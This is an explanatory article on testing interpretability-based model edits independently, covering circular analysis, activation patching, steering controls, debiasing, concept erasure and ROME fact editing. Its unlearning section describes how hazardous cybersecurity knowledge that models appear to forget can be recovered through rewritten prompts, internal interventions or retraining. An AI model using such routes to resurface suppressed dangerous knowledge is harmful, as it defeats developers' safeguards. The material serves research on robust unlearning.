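# Testing model edits independently of the interpretation that suggested them

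## How an interpretation can end up grading its own edit

Interpretability research looks inside neural networks to explain their behaviour. An interpretation is a claim about what an internal part of a model represents or does, for example that a certain layer of a language model stores the capital of France, or that one pattern of internal numbers accompanies false statements. Many interpretations suggest an edit, which is a deliberate change to the model's weights, activations or training, such as overwriting the stored fact or subtracting the pattern. Researchers then use the edit to test the interpretation, which looks right if the model changes as predicted.

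A successful edit supports the interpretation that suggested it only if a wrong interpretation would have failed the test, and often it would have passed. Researchers may judge the edit using the same prompts, score or concept that led them to it, which makes some success almost certain. Brain imaging researchers publicly confronted this error around 2009, and interpretability researchers have begun to adopt their remedies.

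### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer of the model reads from it and adds to it in turn. Layers contain attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, so a head at the end of a sentence can bring forward a name from the beginning. The MLP processes each position separately, through a wide row of units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. Training sets numbers called weights, which the model uses to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model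 still used in much interpretability work, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and a residual stream of 768 numbers.

Researchers get most interpretations of such models from three tools. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from the activations. The second, a sparse autoencoder, learns without labels to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers take each direction, or feature, to stand for one concept, usually after reading the texts that activate it.

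Activation patching goes further than either, because it intervenes. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output moves. In a standard exercise the clean prompt has John handing a drink to someone after a sentence about Mary and John, so the right continuation is "Mary"; the corrupted prompt has different names. Take as the score *g* the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Then

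recovery = (*g* patched − *g* corrupted) / (*g* clean − *g* corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means that the copied activations restored nothing, and 1 means that they restored the clean behaviour in full.

Each tool suggests its own kinds of edit. An experimenter can use a probe's direction as a steering vector, adding it to the activations while the model runs, and developers can put a probe's output into the training objective. The experimenter can also raise or lower a feature's strength. Patching yields a localisation, the claim that the model stores or computes something in a particular place. The experimenter can then change the weights there. Causal tracing, a form of patching, led to the best-known method for editing facts. The experimenter can also ablate the part, which means removing or neutralising it to see what the model does without it.

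### Four things "it worked" can mean

The most modest claim is that the target behaviour changed. To support it, a researcher must measure the behaviour before and after the edit on prompts that played no part in finding the interpretation or tuning the edit.

The claim that the behaviour also changes on new kinds of input is larger, and held-out prompts from the same template cannot support it. Testing it requires distribution shift, which means judging the edit on inputs that differ in kind from those used to design it, such as paraphrases, other languages, long conversations or messages from hostile users. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes robustness to such shifts as one criterion for auditing a circuit, the set of components that supposedly carries out a task.

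No single score can establish that an edit changed little else, since a side effect may turn up anywhere. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steered and unsteered models on the same prompts for language quality, general task ability, and safety and reliability. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures a matrix in which each entry is the slope of one behaviour as the experimenter steers another. Unexpected side effects matter in practice. For example, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding that vectors meant to alter sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, also alter how often attempts to bypass its safety training succeed. Specificity can also fail to generalise. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), interventions that looked safe on standard benchmarks were not safe under adversarial prompts.

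The last claim, that the behaviour changed because of the stated mechanism, can be false even when all the other evidence is in order. Suppose a steering vector is meant to improve reasoning on a task with the answers "true" and "false", and accuracy rises. The vector may have improved the reasoning, or it may only have pushed the model towards "false" on a test set where "false" was usually right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends adding a constant to the logit of the favoured answer and checking whether this simple adjustment does as well as the vector. It also recommends steering on every input, including those the model already answered correctly. If performance on those inputs collapses, the vector has added a bias towards one label rather than improved the reasoning.

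### Circular analysis, from brains to language models

Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels showed a significant change at a threshold of p < 0.001. None did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even at a very lenient threshold.

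The salmon illustrates the problem of multiple comparisons: with enough tests, some will succeed by luck. A related error can remain even after researchers correct for this. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many studies reported correlations between brain activity and personality above .74, roughly the highest that the reliability of the two measurements allows. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated the figures, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had picked the voxels that correlated best with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. This selection guarantees a high correlation even if the two things are unrelated. Vul and colleagues used the same method on temperatures from a weather station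 in Alaska and 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, and got a correlation of −0.87 between temperature and the stocks they selected.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described this error in general terms in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They call it circular analysis, or "double dipping", when researchers use the same data to select something and to measure what they selected, unless the measurement is inherently independent of the selection rule. They found at least one instance in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion can be small or irrelevant to them.

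The bias can also be very large. In one demonstration, researchers used all of a real data set to select voxels before splitting it into training and test halves. A classifier appeared to decode both what kind of object people were seeing and which of two judgments they were making, each with over 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results, because the test half had already been used to choose the voxels. When the researchers selected voxels without the test half, accuracy fell to chance for the judgment and to about 75% for the object, which was still significant. The circular analysis could not have shown that only the object result was real.

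Even a correctly located region can give misleading results when it is tested on the data used to find it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with proper statistical correction. In the same data, the region then appeared to respond more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a sound test would have made this error in about five. Yarkoni (2009) agreed with Vul and colleagues that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed most of the inflation to small samples combined with strict thresholds. Under either explanation, fresh data would reveal the inflation.

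The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose an experimenter ablates 1,024 attention heads one at a time (32 in each of 32 layers) and records how much each ablation raises a benchmark score. No head has any true effect, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. Around 23 heads will show a gain of more than two points, and the best will show a little over three on average. A gain that large would be significant at p < 0.001 if the experimenter had tested only that head. If the experimenter ablates the same head again on fresh prompts, the expected gain is zero, with a standard deviation of about one point.

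A correction for 1,024 attempts would require a gain of about 3.9 points to count as a discovery, which would usually prevent the mistake. It would not give an unbiased estimate of a real but modest effect, because a head with such an effect tends to rank first in the samples where noise has raised its score. Only new data can provide that estimate. Using four times as many prompts would halve both the noise and the spurious gain, bringing the gain down to about 1.6 points.

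*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field has its own version of the fish: a full analysis of a network that contains no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. One of its experiments uses BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and film reviews with positive or negative labels. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin. But the experimenters also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than those. The test they propose is simple. With *B* randomised networks,

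p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

so 20 networks are enough to reach p < 0.05.

Random networks do well here because the words themselves contain much of the answer, and much of that information survives the random layers. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore isolates what training added. Training does sometimes add something. When the experimenters probed a small model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of places, the probes worked clearly better on the final layers than on the randomised versions.

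*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four sources of failure. An estimate can be noisy, every explanation under consideration can fit badly, or several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. The researcher can also measure one thing and claim another, as when a probe's accuracy is taken as evidence that the model uses the concept. New data of the same kind addresses only the noise, so a held-out test set is necessary but not sufficient for an independent test.

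### Four kinds of independence

The most familiar way to keep the test independent is to use different data. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows how thorough the separation has to be. It screened attention heads on one set of prompts, ranked the survivors on a second, froze the list, and only then measured the effect on a third, with different names and sentence templates. If the names had overlapped, the selection could have favored heads that happened to suit those names.

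Researchers can also test a circuit with a different measure from the one they used to select it. They often select a circuit by its faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output, and then cite the same score as proof. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared such scores with the circuits' behaviour on held-out prompts and found that the worse circuit can get the higher score. Among the circuits that one automated method found, this happened 24.4% of the time when the experimenters filled in the missing parts with activations from other prompts, and 46.2% of the time when they filled in the same circuits with averages.

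A third safeguard is a comparison edit chosen without the interpretation. For steering, this is usually a control direction, a random or unrelated vector applied in the same way as the real one to show what any push of that size would do. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) steered several models to correct their decisions about using tools, and the chosen direction passed the controls in five of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, 5 of 20 random vectors matched or beat it. In Mistral-7B it scored +12, against +19 for its exact opposite and +29 for the average random vector, so the content of the direction was not what improved Mistral's decisions. *Prune to Probe* (2026) is stricter. It excludes any case where random interventions have a substantial effect, even if the chosen one has a much larger effect, because the state is then sensitive to disturbance in general.

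An edit can outperform random vectors without being a useful tool. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls for comparison with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, because an edit can outperform every other interpretability method and still work less well than a well-written prompt.

Finally, a person or a separate model has to assess the text that the edited model produces. If a probe supplied the steering direction, the same probe will report more of the concept after steering regardless of what the direction means, because the edit moves the activations along the axis that the probe reads. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so gibberish scored zero even if it expressed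 the concept. They then reported the best of six steering strengths. This is also a small form of selection, so the chosen strength needs a final check on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### What a successful patch leaves open

A patching experiment with clean data and good controls can establish that copying certain activations changes the output. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that this evidence is too weak to justify calling those activations "the mechanism", as papers often do. A successful patch shows that the component is sufficient to shift the behaviour, on average, over the tested prompts. It does not show that the component is necessary (the behaviour would fail without it) or unique (no other component could have the same effect).

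Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them. On the lowest rung, finding that certain activations correlate with a model's refusal of harmful requests shows only that a probe can read refusal from them. On the second rung, an experiment shows that changing those activations changes the refusal rate under the tested conditions. The top rung concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened in a given run if something had been different, and answering that requires assumptions about what stays fixed.

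A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a toy circuit that responds to the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head in one layer brings "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Copying the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run (denoising) is enough to restore the behaviour, but copying the head's clean value is not. Copying corrupted values into a clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour whether it is done at the head, the neuron or the words, which shows that denoising alone would have missed most of the circuit.

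Redundancy creates the opposite problem. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two components A and B each copy an input bit, and the model outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component alone changes nothing. The explanations "only A matters" and "only B matters" both reproduce the model perfectly, and they are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit cannot settle which is right. An intervention that neither explanation was built around can distinguish them. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, which contradicts "only B matters". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a general form of the mismatch between patching and ablation. The effect of a patch depends on the difference between a component's values in the two runs, while the effect of an ablation depends on its value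 in the run under study. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the other.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports, though they attributed this more to loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked 30 papers for a section stating the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion and found none. Their coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so this result is weak evidence about the papers' full text, but a closer audit of ten papers also found no such section.

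Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a task that stands in for the real goal is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the edit would pass that task but fail at the real goal. They are replying to the pragmatic position, defended by Neel Nanda and others in 2025, that researchers should pick such stand-in tasks and judge methods by results. On that view, an edit that does its job may need no further justification. The reply is strongest for safety, where someone may want a model to stay honest in situations that nobody can stage beforehand and so has to rely on the reason the edit worked. Someone who only wants a more polite chatbot can test politeness in the conditions of use.

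### Checking as the results come in

Interpretability experiments rarely follow a fixed plan. A researcher checks the results after 100 runs and again after 500, searches for failures, and stops when the answer seems clear. Each check is another chance to get a good result by luck, and searching for failures changes which cases go into the average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes statistics that stay valid when researchers work this way.

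The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and a score between 0 and 1. If the number of runs *n* is fixed beforehand, a standard bound requires

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

for a margin of ε with error probability δ. A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs. To permit repeated looking, Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a running series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The researcher may then stop whenever the evidence suffices. One way to build the sequence imagines a gambler for every possible value of the true mean, betting against that value as scores arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method discards any value against which a gambler succeeds.

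Searching for failures requires a further correction. The researcher draws some interventions from the declared population and some from wherever failures seem likely, then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the declared population divided by its probability under the actual sampling. The weighted average still refers to the original claim. For someone who scans *K* components and keeps the best, Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error probability by *K*, which raised the threshold to 3.9 points for the 1,024 heads.

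Asiaee tested the method on GPT-2 Small with the Mary-and-John task. The betting approach needed 102 runs to certify that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour, while the standard bound needed 1,875. The guarantee covers only the declared interventions, and changing them can change the result a lot. In a separate test on a small image classifier, a version with half the units of one layer removed agreed with the original 99% of the time when the experimenter swapped each remaining unit's value with probability 0.1, and about 69% of the time at probability 0.5.

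As Asiaee acknowledges, certainty about the recovery figure also doesn't settle what it means. On GPT-2 Small, circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all passed the 90% mark, with estimated recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. Each is sufficient by that standard, and the certificate gives no reason to call any one of them the mechanism.

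## Removing gender from word vectors and hazardous knowledge from language models

Word embeddings offer a simple case of testing an edit with the same interpretation that suggested it. An embedding gives every word a fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and differences between vectors carry meaning too. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to x". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker". Other software used these vectors as inputs, for instance to rank web pages, so the researchers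 wanted to remove the stereotypes and keep the rest of the meaning.

### A bias score that the edit sets to zero

Their main embedding came from Google News articles and had 300 dimensions. They took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. A single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They interpreted this direction, *g*, as gender, with some outside evidence. Crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female various occupations were, and the ratings correlated at 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the line from "she" to "he".

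To score an embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose a set *N* of words that ought to be neutral and averaged the size of their overlap with *g*. In its simplest form the score is

DirectBias = (1/|*N*|) Σ |cos(*w*, *g*)|

For 327 occupations it came to 0.08. The edit then subtracts each neutral word's projection on *g* and rescales what is left to length 1:

*w* new = (*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*‖

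Consider an invented embedding with only two dimensions, where *g* is the horizontal axis.

| Word | Original vector | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (−0.28, −0.96) | (0, −0.96) | (0, −1) |

The bias score falls from 0.56 to 0, but the vertical coordinate still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain", so anyone can use it to sort the words as before. The zero is also no evidence that the horizontal axis stands for gender, because the researchers would have got the same result if they had picked a direction at random, subtracted every word's projection on it and measured bias along it.

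Bolukbasi and colleagues presented the zero as a mathematical property of their algorithm, and they ran other checks. A program listed the 150 best analogies to "she is to he", and crowd workers judged which of them reflected a stereotype. The share judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6% after the edit. The judges were independent of the edit, but the program chose the analogies by looking for pairs of words whose difference ran parallel to "she" minus "he", which is close to the direction the edit had suppressed. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy moved by less than half a point, which is decent evidence that the edit did little other damage.

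The researchers also knew that bias could remain between neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both words had female associations. They measured this indirect bias by how much the similarity of two words changes when *g* is removed, so this measure is also zero once the edit has removed *g* from both words. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias, but offered the softball example as a promising sign because "receptionist" and "waitress" moved down the list after the edit.

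### What remained in the debiased vectors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested the edited vectors without using the gender direction to measure success. It also tested GN-GloVe, a 2018 embedding trained to concentrate gender information in one coordinate that users can discard.

In the first test, a clustering algorithm divided the 500 most male and 500 most female words, as ranked by the original vectors, into two groups without seeing any labels. In the second, a classifier learned from 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and was tested on the other 4,000. The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so it was not limited to a single direction. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

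| Accuracy at recovering a word's original gender association | Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, before debiasing | 99.9% | 100% |
| Clustering, after debiasing | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, before debiasing | 98.25% | 98.65% |
| Classifier, after debiasing | 88.88% | 96.53% |

The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from a standard embedding trained on the same text.

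Most of the information survived because subtracting one direction out of 300 barely changes how similar most words are. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-associated words among each profession's nearest neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit reduced the correlation between that count and the profession's original bias only from 0.747 to 0.606.

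These accuracies probably overstate how much a classifier could recover about ordinary words, since both tests used the most strongly gendered ones. They also show only that the information is available, and a given application might not use it. Gonen and Goldberg worried about a résumé classifier that never sees an applicant's gender but learns to prefer words that cluster with male ones. The edit failed for that use, even though it changed the vectors exactly as its formula specified. They concluded that the gender direction is a good indicator of a word's gender associations but does not contain all of them.

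### What linear erasure guarantees

One response is to remove more directions. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects the vectors so that this classifier can no longer detect it, then repeats the process with a new classifier trained on the projected vectors. One round is not enough because several directions can each carry part of the concept.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a formula. It relies on a theorem about the mean vector of each class, such as the average vector for biographies of women and the average for biographies of men. If the means are identical and the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess that ignores the vectors. This is because a linear probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's mean, and when the means are identical,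 the probe's output there is the same for every class, just like a constant guess. The converse is also true: if no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, the means are identical.

The method therefore moves the means together while changing the vectors as little as possible. It rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction, finds the part that covaries with the labels, reverses the rescaling and subtracts that part:

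*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*X*])

Here *W* applies the rescaling, *W*⁺ reverses it, and *P* projects onto the directions that covary with the concept. For a concept with two classes, the edit removes at most one direction.

Two groups can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two groups are the same size, one split evenly between the values −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. Both average zero, so the guarantee holds, but a classifier that squares the values separates the groups perfectly. Even a linear rule can have better than chance accuracy. Assigning every value above 1.5 to the first group and the rest to the second is right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking, where a linear score can stay informative after erasure because the theorem concerns expected convex loss. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can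 stop nonlinear classifiers in general without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. When the *LEACE* researchers erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer detect it. They also trained a classifier to predict each person's profession and measured the gap in its accuracy between men and women in the same profession. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. The average vectors for men and women can be equal across all biographies and still differ among nurses or surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore considers a separate constraint within each category of the task.

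### Removing random directions as a control

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

Removing anything from a network tends to harm it, so Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with the removal of the same number of random directions. *LEACE* uses this control when erasing part of speech from larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a Meta language model, prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte of text both with no intervention and with random directions removed at every layer. Erasing part of speech raised it to 1.73, an increase that the loss of some directions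 could not by itself explain.

A second erasure method in the same experiment, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), also erases part of speech, but it raised the error to 3.24. The extra harm must come from other useful information that SAL removed. The random-direction control doesn't detect this, because a random direction is unlikely to carry much information, while a direction chosen for one concept often carries others. Someone who had used only SAL would have passed the control and overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech. Comparing two erasers that target the same concept is a better check for this mistake.

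### Unlearning in language models

Developers face a larger version of the word-vector problem when they try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. They often measure success with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering* describes the usual goal as lowering the model's accuracy on WMDP while preserving its scores on general benchmarks. Its method starts from the interpretation that a model's internal representations encode its knowledge. It trains the model with one objective that disturbs those representations on hazardous material and another that protects everything else.

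A low score may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it in answer to a test question. By 2024 there was evidence for the second explanation in one prominent method, RMU. The research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that RMU mostly works by adding a lot of "junk" to the residual stream when the topic is hazardous, and that the model became mostly coherent again once the researchers removed the junk.

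In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap extended the question to many methods at once in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The two Anthropic researchers studied public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that other developers had trained to forget the material in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), there were 23 checkpoints, each with about 460,000 neurons, and the test set holds 1,987 questions.

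On the standard test, where the model picks A, B, C or D, some checkpoints scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave the text of each answer. Of the 23 checkpoints, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The questions were the same, so the change in scoring alone revealed what the standard score did not show.

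Examining the neurons helped explain how the scores had fallen. In one family of methods, which includes those that looked most successful on the standard test, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger, setting off a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation. In the other family, which includes gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. These methods greatly amplify neurons that are active on all kinds of text.

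Shone and Dunlap also intervened on the models. In several checkpoints, reversing a small part of the internal change made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. A high ranking alone could mean only that the wording of some questions gives the answer away, but that would not explain why an answer returns after an internal change. The intervention could still have put the knowledge back instead of uncovering it. The companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), makes this less likely, since it found that individual facts are usually spread over many neurons. According to 新智元, the researchers had to alter between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 facts, out of 18 they tried.

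That experiment also suggests what real removal might look like. When the researchers disabled the neurons that helped one model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. The experiment also suggests that clean removal is hard because one neuron can contribute to more than one fact. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so deleting the hazardous fact could damage the harmless one.

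Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide" the knowledge. The hedge is reasonable because nine of the 23 checkpoints did not meet the ranking criterion. But neither the low test score nor a failure to find the knowledge with one new measure establishes that it is gone.

### When hiding is enough

For some uses, a model that never gives the dangerous answer is safe, whatever its neurons contain. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and wants to stop casual users from getting harmful instructions, suppressing the answer provides much of the protection that deleting it would, and the company can add filters and monitoring.

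Hiding information from a determined user is harder, even if the user can only write prompts. In a controlled study that Microsoft Research described in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but changed questions and strategic prompts could still recover it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests. A company that relies on hiding therefore has to test it against people trying to get around it. Hiding someone's personal data also doesn't fulfil a promise to delete it, because the data is still in the model.

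Hiding knowledge offers the least protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone can then retrain or edit the model without a company filter to stop them. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from those. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its original level. Since the retraining had not supplied those facts, the models must still have held them.

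Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that erased knowledge can be recovered partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into a vector when it enters a language model. They propose editing that table as well. For a model with public weights, retraining the edited model on part of the erased material to see whether the rest comes back is a more informative test than asking the original questions. A low score on those questions would be poor evidence that the edit had worked.

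## Editing facts where causal tracing locates them

Fact editing tries to replace a language model's knowledge, usually one statement at a time, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. For example, an edit can change a model's completion of "The Space Needle is in downtown" from "Seattle" to "Paris". The best-known method starts from an interpretation of where the model stores the old fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues published both the interpretation and the edit in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* in 2022, and they used the edit's success as evidence for the interpretation. Later tests found that the edits do change the model's answer, but that they often work just as well in layers where the interpretation does not place the fact.

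### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing applies activation patching to a single sentence, which the model reads three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses. On a similar prompt it fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
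3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the vector from the clean run and lets the model finish. If "Seattle" returns, that vector carried enough information to recover the fact.

The score for each position is

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of how much restoring each state helps recover the right answer. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers near the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model is about to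 answer there.

Restoring the MLP and attention outputs separately tested which part of the layer was responsible. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. When the MLPs were frozen in their corrupted state, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so the restored information had been acting through MLPs in later layers.

Based on this, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output its memorised properties, and that attention later carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

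### Writing a new fact into the weights

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first produces the neuron activations, and the second, *W*, turns them into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory of keys and values. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value is the vector that *W* returns for it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes *W* so that the same key returns a different value:

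*W* new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *k* is the subject's key, averaged over short texts that end in the subject's name. The method uses gradient descent to find the new value *v*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The matrix *C* summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is the scaled difference between *v* and the current value.

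Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which equals *v*. The output for any other key *k*′ also changes, in proportion to (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*′. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the Space Needle's would get 80% of the change, and a perpendicular key would get none. The edit is therefore most likely to affect similar subjects too.

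Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a data set of 21,919 false statements, to test whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and whether it affects similar subjects. After ROME edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases on the edited prompt and 99.1% on paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well on paraphrases, but the true answer was more probable in only 10.3% of cases for similar subjects.

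They also tried the edit at each layer and token of GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the region they had found by causal tracing. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

The score on the edited prompt is weak evidence that the edited layer held the original association, because gradient descent optimised *v* to produce the answer that the test counts as correct. This can succeed in any layer whose output can still influence the prediction, whatever that layer held before. The paraphrases and similar subjects are a fairer test, since they were not used to optimise *v*. But they measure how well the new association generalises, and it could generalise well from a layer that never held the old one.

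### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the link for individual facts. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, then an edit in layer 6 should work better for facts that trace strongly to layer 6. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was some knowledge to locate. They traced each fact and then edited it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their main measure of success was

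rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor normally edit, but editing still changed them. Hase and colleagues also used regression to explain the variation in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of it, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

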